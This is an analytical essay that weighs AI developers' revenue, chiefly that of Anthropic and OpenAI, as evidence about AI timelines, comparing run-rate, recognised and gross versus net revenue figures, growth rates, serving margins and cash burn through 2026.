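# AI developer revenue and usage growth as evidence about AI timelines

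## Why revenue might say something about AI timelines

AI timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and forecasters usually express them as probability distributions. For example, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance of fully automated coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% by 2085. Here, "short" timelines are those that predict arrival within about five years, and "long" timelines are those that predict it later.

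Opinions on AI timelines vary widely. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, and the economist William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a century. Erdil's own median estimate for the full automation of work that people can do remotely was about 20 years.

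Some of this disagreement is about which event is being forecast. Many forecasters use the term "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers took the phrase to mean something smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any other on the charts, including those around the Black Death, the world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions.

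Some forecasters now look to AI developers' revenue for evidence about these dates. The two largest developers by revenue are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at an annual rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

### Why look at sales at all

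Erdil compared trends that a forecaster might extrapolate and concluded that revenue was probably the most reliable. Customers pay for work they want done, so revenue is at least close to a measure of AI's ability to do people's jobs. He found problems with most of the alternatives. No benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a score) captures the ability to automate remote work. Labour's share of the US economy has moved so little that extrapolating it gives timelines of a century or more. People often seem to extrapolate how impressive AI looks, but nobody knows how impressive a system must look before it can do most jobs.

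Benchmarks also become less useful for tracking progress as models approach the maximum score. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best models had effectively reached the top of METR's test suite. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, eases the problem by combining about 40 benchmarks into one score per model, but its units are abstract. Revenue is measured in dollars every year and is limited only by the size of the economy.

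Revenue is also harder to game than benchmark scores. Wiblin observes that developers tend to get large gains when they concentrate on a particular narrow skill, so a benchmark score can rise without anybody's work getting easier. Customers, however, can stop paying for a product that gives them nothing. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, builds on this by arguing that accusations of hype are more convincing about share valuations than about consumption, because people who use AI every day are unlikely to be mistaken about its value to them. That seems right for individual subscribers but less obviously right for companies, where managers buy the product and staff are supposed to use it. Developers also choose which revenue figures to publish and how to define them, so revenue can still be gamed to some extent.

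Revenue may add evidence that benchmarks don't provide, because the two don't move in step. When Ajeya Cotra scored her 2025 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue. She expected the leading developers' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. Her baseline was probably too low, which would explain part of the miss.

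Revenue contributes to AI progress as well as reflecting it. It pays for computing power and attracts investors who pay for more, which lets developers train better models. You and Bye describe this as a feedback loop. A forecaster could therefore shorten their timeline because of strong sales, even if they learned nothing new from those sales about what today's models can do.

### How developers earn the money

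A subscription gives one person access to an app such as ChatGPT for a flat monthly fee. Software companies more often use a model through an API, the interface that connects it to other software, and pay by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) that models read and write. Every request requires inference, which means running a trained model, so heavier use costs the developer more. API customers pay more as they use more, but subscribers pay the same fee. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts, which can combine staff accounts with a commitment to buy a certain amount of usage.

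The revenue mix differs between companies. Anthropic took about $3.8 billion in 2025 from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT's mass audience; *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes students using it for homework and parents using it to plan trips. In January 2026, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended adding advertising to ChatGPT as a way to serve people who cannot pay, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Advertising revenue comes from advertisers rather than users, so it is less closely tied to how useful the answers are.

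Developers also sell through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

Whatever the channel, one identity holds for each product:

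$$\text{revenue} = \text{price per unit} \times \text{units sold}$$

Revenue's growth factor is the growth factor of the price per token times that of the number of tokens sold. If the price falls to a quarter while the number sold rises twelvefold, revenue triples because customers have found much more for cheap AI to do. Revenue also triples if the price triples and volume stays the same, but then customers are paying more for the same quantity, perhaps because each token now does better work, or perhaps because supply is short.

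The unit can be anything countable, including chips. Erdil divided the industry's revenue by its stock of computing power and got roughly $10,000 a year for the equivalent of one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. He found that this figure stayed fairly constant from ChatGPT's launch to April 2025, even though models improved dramatically, so the growth in revenue came from running more chips. This is evidence against the idea that the early boom happened because each unit of computation became more valuable.

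Later figures for Anthropic look different. Wiblin reports that its gross margin on inference, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. Each dollar spent serving customers brought in about $1.60 at the start of that year and more than $3.30 at the end. Either higher prices or lower serving costs could produce that change, and Wiblin notes some dispute over which costs to include.

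### From capability to a reported figure

Capability can lead to revenue by making a model useful, so that people use it and pay for it, and the payments are then counted in a reported figure. A forecaster who uses revenue as evidence about capability has to reason backwards through these steps, any of which can fail.

A capable model may still be too unreliable to be useful. According to an internal METR rule of thumb that Wiblin relays, of the tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, it completes about a third every time, a third some of the time and a third never. An employer cannot hand over a job to a model that unreliable. Small gains in reliability per step can also make a model suddenly much more useful. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it finishes without error in about 36% of attempts; at 99.5% per step, it finishes in about 78%.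 Wiblin's account of late 2025 fits this pattern. He says most people found AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) too unreliable to use until Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made few enough mistakes per step that delegating became faster than doing the work oneself. Revenue then surged, although capability had been climbing steadily.

Useful models can go unused. A hospital might spend two years on legal review before using a model that drafts discharge letters, even if the model would save it hours a day.

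AI use often generates no revenue for the developer. A student can use ChatGPT's free tier, and a firm can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer. Even paying customers give the developer only part of the value they gain. If a $20 subscription saves $200 worth of work, the developer's capture share (the fraction of the value created that it receives as revenue) is 10%. Customers can also pay for AI they barely use. For example, a company might buy accounts for all its staff because its competitors did, even though few employees ever log in.

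Finally, reported revenue depends on accounting methods. According to Reuters' analysis, cloud companies kept about 16% of Anthropic's sales through them in 2025. You and Bye point out that Anthropic books the customer's full payment as revenue, while OpenAI books only the share that the cloud company passes on. At that rate, a $100 sale would add $100 to revenue under Anthropic's method and about $84 under OpenAI's.

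Revenue figures depend on the definition used. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue takes recent revenue, often a single month's, and scales it up to a year. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of subscriptions and other repeating sales, though companies define it differently. These numbers diverge when a business is growing fast. Reuters reported that Anthropic's recognised revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, while You and Bye put its run-rate at the end of that year at $9 billion. Much of the public discussion has relied on run-rates. Recognised figures became easier to check on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits before selling shares to the US public.

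### Two claims that run in opposite directions

People who cite revenue in arguments about timelines often conflate the claim that transformative AI would bring very large revenue with the claim that very large revenue shows transformative AI is near.

AI that could do most of the economy's work would plausibly be worth a large part of the economy's income, but the revenue might come late. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what happens inside a developer. Its Automated Coder (AC) arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI that can fully automate AI research and development, choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the top human researcher, so that human researchers become obsolete. A developer could reach either milestone with a model it had not yet sold.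 Competition could also drive prices down until most of the gain went to customers. Modest revenue is therefore weaker evidence against short timelines than it first appears.

How strongly revenue supports short timelines depends on how likely the same revenue would be if transformative AI were still far away. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to transformative AI within five years, then sees a revenue figure that had a 90% chance of occurring if that hypothesis is true. If the figure had a 60% chance of occurring otherwise, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecaster should move from 20% to about 27%. If it had only a 10% chance of occurring otherwise, the ratio is 9 and the forecaster should move to about 69%. The dispute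 is over how likely the revenue would be if the hypothesis were false.

Very large revenue could plausibly appear without transformative AI. Electricity is the usual example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. It supports vast industries, yet electrification was part of the second industrial revolution, which falls well below the bar for transformative impact on Muehlhauser's charts. Similarly, You and Bye argue that if combined AI revenue passed $300 billion a year and capabilities then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, because new users would keep adopting existing models.

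The speed of revenue growth is stronger evidence than the size of the revenue. Slow diffusion of roughly today's systems might produce an enormous figure over ten or fifteen years, but it is much harder to see how it could do so in two, when customers would not have had time to reorganise their work around the product. A useful signpost (an observation that a forecaster names in advance as a reason to change a timeline) therefore needs a date as well as an amount. One candidate from the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is revenue from AI coding tools being on track to soon exceed the combined income of all software engineers.

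Forecasters weigh this evidence differently. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates when the Automated Coder milestone will arrive partly from revenue, alongside METR's task lengths and coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The project's forecasters give uplift the most weight, partly because they find it clearer what level of uplift would correspond to the milestone. Erdil uses revenue more as a check on what is possible. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years about a 30% chance because revenue growth would lead there if it didn't slow, but he expected it to slow. Yarrow Bouchard, replying to Schubert, argues that the growth so far fits equally well with an investment bubble, or with narrow AI that is useful but leads nowhere near general intelligence.

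Bouchard objects that a trend has no predictive value without a causal explanation. You and Bye do identify the causal question that matters, which is whether each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption or a single wave is now under way and will level off. In the first case, revenue can keep climbing as long as models improve.

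## Establish what a reported revenue figure measures

A forecaster who wants to know whether one wave of adoption is levelling off or another is beginning needs a revenue series in which every figure measures the same thing, but published figures measure different things. The newsletter thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to 30 September 2026 as $35 billion. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion. The run-rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, as calculated in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), and $81 billion a month later. A journalist could fairly describe any of these figures as Anthropic's annual revenue.

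### Turning recent sales into a yearly figure

Anthropic calculates its run-rate in two parts, which Ehsan takes from the company's amended prospectus:

$$\text{run-rate} = 13 \times \text{usage fees over the last 28 days} + 12 \times \text{monthly subscription fees}$$

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Each period also contains four weekends, so the usage part doesn't vary with the calendar as a monthly total would.

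The method assumes that the last four weeks will repeat for a year. Suppose a bank spends $10 million in October on having Claude rewrite an old payments system, and then stops. Anthropic earns $10 million, but its run-rate at the end of October rises by $130 million. If usage keeps growing, however, the run-rate will understate what the company earns over the next year.

According to Ehsan, Anthropic warns that the run-rate is not a forecast, that nobody has independently verified it and that holidays can affect it. The company also expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

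Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a metric from the software industry, where customers typically sign up for a year at a fixed price per user. It fits AI developers poorly. Anthropic expects usage fees to remain the "substantial majority" of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* points out that many of its customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending whenever they like. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A strict ARR figure would therefore leave out most of Anthropic's revenue, and when the press reports ARR for an AI developer, it usually means a run-rate.

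OpenAI's version adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. That sounds close to Anthropic's method, but the description doesn't specify how long "recent" is or whether the total includes advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI says has reached $3 billion a year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that other companies annualise their bookings. Bookings are signed customer contracts, so they can include money that nobody has spent yet.

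Recognised revenue is harder to inflate than a run-rate, but it lags behind a growing company's current sales. If revenue grows smoothly by a factor of *g* each year, then

$$\frac{\text{revenue over the past year}}{\text{current yearly pace}} = \frac{1 - 1/g}{\ln g}$$

When a company's revenue triples every year, its revenue over the past year is 61% of its current annualized revenue, and when revenue grows twelvefold every year, the share is 37%. So if two companies have the same sales today, the faster-growing one will report less revenue for the past year.

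### What Anthropic's prospectus settled

An S-1 must contain audited annual accounts, so Anthropic's revenue figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 ($41 million, $386 million and $4.59 billion, as Financial Express lists them) are the most reliable in the series. Quarterly figures in these filings are usually unaudited, though the company is still legally liable for them. The run-rate is the least reliable of the three kinds of figure.

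Anthropic left its third-quarter revenue blank when it first filed in October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. It supplied the number on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and added the October run-rate in a second amendment on 10 November. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The amount raised is close to the $81 billion run-rate only by coincidence. The fourth-quarter results will be the first that Anthropic reports as a listed company.

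Earlier leaks also proved accurate when checked against the filing. Reuters took its figure for 2025 revenue from a leaked copy, and the audited accounts matched it. Bloomberg's figure for the third quarter, which thezvi relayed, was $16.8 billion, within 1% of the $16.96 billion that Anthropic later filed. The run-rate formula had leaked too. In May, Willison (2026) quoted it from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who attributed it to "a person familiar with the matter". These few matches don't make every leak reliable, but they suggest that a forecaster should worry less about invented amounts than about undefined ones.

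Revenue also differs from profit, and some of the prospectus's loss figures are easy to misread. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Over nine months, its operating loss was $1.26 billion and its net loss was $104 billion. Sacra attributes $94 billion of that net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can later exchange for shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did the debt, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The net loss therefore came mostly from Anthropic's rising valuation and shows almost nothing about how its products are selling.

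### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic records cloud sales at the full price the customer pays, a method called gross booking, while OpenAI uses net booking. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna explained to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

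To compare the two companies, a forecaster has to know how much the cloud companies keep. The filing suggests they took a larger cut in 2026 than the 16% that Reuters calculated for 2025. Anthropic's cloud sales were about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of $16.3 billion. Hindustan Times reports that the fees Anthropic paid to channel partners, which include the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that increase went to the cloud companies, their cut was about 35%, but it could be lower because some of the money may have gone to other partners.

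On a net basis, Anthropic's first-half revenue would have been about $15.0 billion at the lower rate and $13.6 billion at the higher one. If the cloud share was the same in October, the $81 billion run-rate would be between $67 billion and $75 billion. That is still well above OpenAI's $50 billion, so the booking method doesn't change which company has more revenue.

The choice between gross and net revenue matters even less for growth. Anthropic's gross revenue grows somewhat faster than its net revenue because the share of cloud sales is rising. But even if cloud providers took a 35% cut, using net revenue would reduce total growth from 2023 to the first half of 2026 by only about 13%, and revenue grew several hundredfold in that period. A forecaster who wants a growth rate can mostly ignore the difference as long as the whole series uses the same method.

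### OpenAI's $40 billion, $70 billion and $50 billion

OpenAI's figures show that reported revenue for the same month can differ when the method changes. Reports put its annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August 2026, nearly $70 billion in late September and about $50 billion in October, but the last two figures both describe September. Mills (2026) reported the higher one in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed people familiar with the company's finances, and reported the lower one nine days later.

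Mills says the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. A person familiar with the matter gave much the same account in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

Switching to gross booking would add (1 − *s*)*G* to OpenAI's revenue, where *G* is the total customers pay through partners and *s* is the share OpenAI keeps. To explain the gap, this amount must be $20 billion. If OpenAI kept 84% of each sale, as Reuters estimates Anthropic does, partner sales would have to be $125 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire revenue under either method. At 65%, they would have to be $57 billion, and OpenAI's share of them would make up about three-quarters of its $50 billion in revenue. That is hard to believe of a company built on ChatGPT subscriptions. If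 OpenAI kept only 20%, $25 billion of partner sales would be enough, or $20 billion if it leaves cloud sales out altogether, as Reuters describes. So grossing up can explain the gap only if OpenAI books a much smaller part of its partner sales than Anthropic would keep after fees.

Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a different account, in which investors knew the August figure of $40 billion, heard from OpenAI that revenue had grown by 70%, and applied that growth to it. The result is $68 billion, which is close enough to the leaked number to suggest that the leak may have come from this calculation.

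The 70% would make sense if it described growth over the whole third quarter. Annualized revenue would then have been about $29 billion at the end of June ($50 billion divided by 1.7). That is plausible, because OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, and the $40 billion figure for August falls between $29 billion and $50 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed this inference.

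The $40 billion and $50 billion figures can therefore belong to one series. A forecaster should leave out the $70 billion figure, which can't yet be reconciled with them because the reports differ even on whether OpenAI or its investors produced it. Including it would make OpenAI's revenue appear to jump by 75% in a month and then fall sharply.

OpenAI's figure was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times. Forlini (2026) covered the same report in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. Two readings of $50 billion taken two months apart mean there was roughly no growth, whereas a "stagnating" growth rate would normally mean steady growth.

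### The revenue history since 2023

Before the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue history came from leaks and funding announcements. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* cited unnamed sources who put the run-rate at nearly $1 billion in December 2024, $2 billion in March 2025 and $3 billion soon afterwards. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* reported that Anthropic later gave the same $1 billion starting point when it announced a run-rate of $5 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* adds figures for July 2025 and January 2026. The early 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026) and Willison (2026), who collected the company's statements.

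A revenue series should exclude targets. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026. Anthropic had passed the top of that range by April 2026.

The table gives recognised revenue and run-rates separately. Anthropic's figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 come from subtracting known quarters from longer totals, using the 2025 figures in ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI's run-rate for 2023 comes from the January 2026 post by its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

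| Company and measure | Date or period | Amount | Type of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, recognised | 2023 | $41 million | Audited accounts, via Financial Express |
| | 2024 | $386 million | Audited accounts, via Financial Express |
| | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Audited accounts, via Financial Express |
| | Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | Prospectus, via ABC Color |
| | Q4 2025 | $2.05 billion | Subtraction |
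| | Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | Subtraction |
| | Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | Prospectus, via Financial Express |
| | Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | Prospectus, via Financial Express |
| Anthropic, run-rate | December 2024 | nearly $1 billion | Unnamed sources, via Asianet Newsable |
| | March 2025 | $2 billion | Unnamed sources, via Asianet Newsable |
| | about June 2025 | $3 billion | Unnamed sources, via Asianet Newsable |
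| | July 2025 | $4 billion | Press report, The Next Web |
| | August 2025 | $5 billion | Company statement, via Asianet Newsable |
| | October 2025 | nearly $7 billion | Company statement, via Asianet Newsable |
| | January 2026 | over $9 billion | Press report, The Next Web |
| | February 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement, via Willison |
| | April 2026 | $30 billion | Blog post, Willison |
| | May 2026 | $47 billion | Press report, Fortune |
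| | July 2026 | over $65 billion | Unnamed sources, via Reuters |
| | 30 September 2026 | about $71 billion | Calculation by Ehsan |
| | 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Prospectus, via Ehsan |
| OpenAI, revenue for the period | 2024 | $3.7 billion | Press report, via Asianet Newsable |
| | Q1 2026 | about $5.7 billion | Press report, via Augment |
| | Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | Press report, Reuters |
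| OpenAI, run-rate | 2023 | $2 billion | Company statement, Friar |
| | 2024 | $6 billion | Press report, Reuters |
| | start of 2026 | $20 billion | Press report, Reuters |
| | August 2026 | over $40 billion | Press report, via Business Today |
| | September 2026 | nearly $70 billion (unreconciled) | Unnamed sources, via Mills |
| | September 2026 | almost $50 billion | Unnamed source, via Reuters |
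| | end of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources, via Hindustan Times |

None of the OpenAI figures in the table are audited. The company filed a prospectus confidentially in June, and until it publishes one, the only sources for its revenue history will be its own statements and leaks.

Anthropic's reported run-rates can be checked against its audited revenue. Joining the 2025 run-rates with straight lines and averaging over the year gives a little over $4 billion, about a tenth below the $4.59 billion in the audited accounts. Part of the gap exists because a run-rate is based on the four weeks before its date, when sales were lower. So the run-rates that Anthropic announced and others leaked in 2025 were, if anything, slightly too low. This is reassuring because people often suspect companies of using run-rates to exaggerate their revenue.

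### Four growth rates for one company

To compare growth over different lengths of time, a forecaster converts each to a yearly factor. If revenue goes from R₁ to R₂ in *m* months, that factor is

$$g = \left(\frac{R_2}{R_1}\right)^{12/m}$$

Applied to Anthropic, this formula gives four quite different answers:

- The run-rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later. That is a ninefold increase, or 14x a year.
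- Third-quarter revenue was 12x what it had been a year earlier.
- Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, which is 4.6x a year.
- The run-rate rose by about 14% in October alone, which is 4.8x a year.

If the first rate lasted another year, Anthropic would go from $81 billion to over $1.1 trillion, while at the third rate it would reach about $370 billion.

Most of the disagreement comes from two exceptional quarters. Anthropic's revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 144% in the second, before slowing to 47% in the third, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. The table adds growth of about 48% for the last quarter of 2025. Multiplying the four quarters together reproduces the yearly figure:

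$$1.48 \times 2.31 \times 2.44 \times 1.47 \approx 12.3$$

The 12x therefore averages two quarters in which revenue grew at nearly 5x a year with two in which it grew at about 30x a year or more. The 14x is higher because it is measured from the end of 2025, which leaves out one of the slower quarters. On this breakdown, Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026 was close to its rate before the unusual surge.

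Quarterly figures also obscure when growth happened. Comparing the second quarter with the third in effect compares mid-May with mid-August, while run-rates can show what happened afterwards. Anthropic's run-rate was already over $65 billion in July, so it rose by at most 9% over the next two months, equivalent to about 1.7x a year, before rising 14% in October. Growth seems to have nearly stalled in late summer and then recovered, which the 4.6x figure doesn't show.

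However, one month is a weak basis for a trend. The $71 billion and $81 billion figures are rounded to the nearest billion, so the yearly growth factor could be anywhere from 4.1 to 5.7. thezvi also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If they do, October's rise could be partly due to customers returning from holiday. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes the seasonal effect, but takes months to show a change of direction.

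A forecaster interested in AI as a whole also has to allow for customers who switch developers, since some of Anthropic's growth probably came from customers leaving OpenAI. Adding the two companies' run-rates removes this effect. The total rose from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to about $131 billion at the end of October 2026, taking OpenAI's run-rate as $50 billion throughout the autumn. That is 6x a year, less than half of Anthropic's rate over the same ten months. The combined rate is probably better for most arguments about timelines, even though it mixes gross and net booking.

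### Fitting a trend

All of these growth rates depend on a choice of two dates. Fitting a trend to the whole series avoids that. Epoch AI keeps a public dataset on AI companies that collects reported revenue alongside funding, staff and computing power, and it fits exponential trends to the revenue. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln R = a + bt$$

Here *R* is revenue, *t* is time in years, and the yearly growth factor is $e^b$. Fitting the line means choosing *a* and *b* so that it passes as close as possible to all the points.

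Fitting such a line to Anthropic's thirteen run-rates in the table gives growth of about 12x a year, but the line fits badly. It gives about $34 billion for late May 2026, when the reported figure was $47 billion, and about $98 billion for the end of October, when the reported figure was $81 billion. Several points in a row fall above the line and then several below, which suggests that growth didn't have one constant rate. A forecast that extended the line would start a fifth too high.

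Companies also choose when to report revenue. Anthropic announced its $5 billion and $14 billion figures when it was raising money, and companies raise money more easily when sales are going well. A fitted trend can't correct for months in which a company preferred not to publish. Regular quarterly accounts will cover those months, which is one reason Anthropic's listing should improve the evidence.

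### Google, xAI and the Chinese developers

The series covers only two companies because the others are much harder to measure. Google sells its Gemini models through a cloud division that also sells Anthropic's models and rents computing power to Anthropic. Ehsan reports that the division's revenue grew by 103%, but that figure combines all of these businesses with ordinary cloud storage and hosting. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, but the company doesn't disclose how much of that came from Anthropic.

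xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from the combined company, according to Hindustan Times. SpaceX's AI revenue could therefore rise steeply because a competitor's models are popular, even if demand for xAI's own Grok models doesn't grow.

There is even less public evidence for China. In 2025 Asianet Newsable described Baidu's Ernie models and Alibaba's Qwen models as growing rapidly "according to company statements", but it gave no revenue for either. Both companies earn most of their money from other businesses, so their total sales are no substitute for figures on revenue from the models.

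These gaps mean the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic is a lower bound on what customers pay for AI models. They also affect growth rates. If a company moves its spending from Gemini to Claude, the two-company total rises although nobody is buying more AI, and if it moves its spending from Claude to Qwen, the total falls.

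## Correct for prices, subsidies and circular financing

Revenue is good evidence of AI's usefulness only if customers would keep buying at prices that cover the developer's costs. Suppose an answer costs $3 to produce and the developer sells it for $1. Investors pay the other $2, and some customers buy answers they would not buy at $3, so revenue overstates demand. Free access and price cuts, by contrast, make revenue understate demand.

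### Serving customers and training models

A developer pays serving costs on every request, but training costs come before the first sale and don't depend on how many customers the model attracts. If the price doesn't cover serving, the developer loses money on every sale, and the sale is weak evidence that the customer values the answer at what it costs to serve. If the price covers serving but not training, customers value today's model at more than it costs to run, and investors are paying for the next one.

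Anthropic charges customers much more than it spends on serving them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Serving took $2.4 billion of an $8.9 billion compute bill, and most of the rest went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The change in margin matters when fitting a long revenue trend, because prices in early 2025 barely covered the cost of running the model.

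The 85% depends on how Anthropic divides its compute bill between customers and research. Anthropic runs every workload on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose its method, so it could have counted some of the cost of serving customers as research. But its revenue was 1.8 times the whole bill, so even if it had spent every compute dollar on customers, it would have kept 45 cents of each dollar of revenue before salaries and partner fees.

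Dividing revenue by total compute spending avoids the allocation problem. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the company earned $0.40 per dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. The ratio includes training compute, so it isn't a margin, and a developer could raise it by training less. It also rises when demand exceeds forecasts, because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and a surge of customers adds revenue but little compute spending.

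Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In a shortage, a seller can charge more and its chips rarely sit idle. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) points out that utilisation sets the real cost of a token, so busy chips also lower that cost. The 85% could therefore shrink as new capacity arrives.

Extra demand already seems to cost more to serve than the average suggests. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents of compute for each extra dollar of revenue, up from 32 cents a quarter earlier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amended filing, which attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under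 multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Some of the extra compute probably went to training, so serving the new customers may have cost less than 80 cents per extra dollar of revenue.

If Anthropic had charged about 4% more and lost no customers, it would have had no operating loss for the first nine months of 2026, even counting training costs. Without the donation charge, it would have had no loss at its actual prices. Anthropic would therefore very likely keep its current sales if its prices covered its costs.

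OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Inference costs had quadrupled, partly because OpenAI, too, bought expensive capacity at short notice. Its revenue covered the cost of serving its models but fell far short of its total costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The smaller figure matches OpenAI's adjusted margin of −109%, so it probably leaves out costs such as share-based pay. To cover all its costs, OpenAI would have had to charge 2.1 to 2.4 times as much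 without losing any customers.

Investors cover the gap. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its forecast of 2026 cash burn was $8 billion in early 2025, then rose to $17 billion, $25 billion, and now $45 billion. But its early 2026 forecast for 2026 and 2027 combined was $82 billion, and the new one is $85 billion, so most of the latest increase is cash burn that OpenAI had previously expected in 2027. OpenAI also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which would reduce cash burn from about $1.29 per dollar of revenue to $0.38.

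OpenAI's plan through 2030 still relies on outside money. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reports a forecast of $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion in spending on computing power and infrastructure alone.

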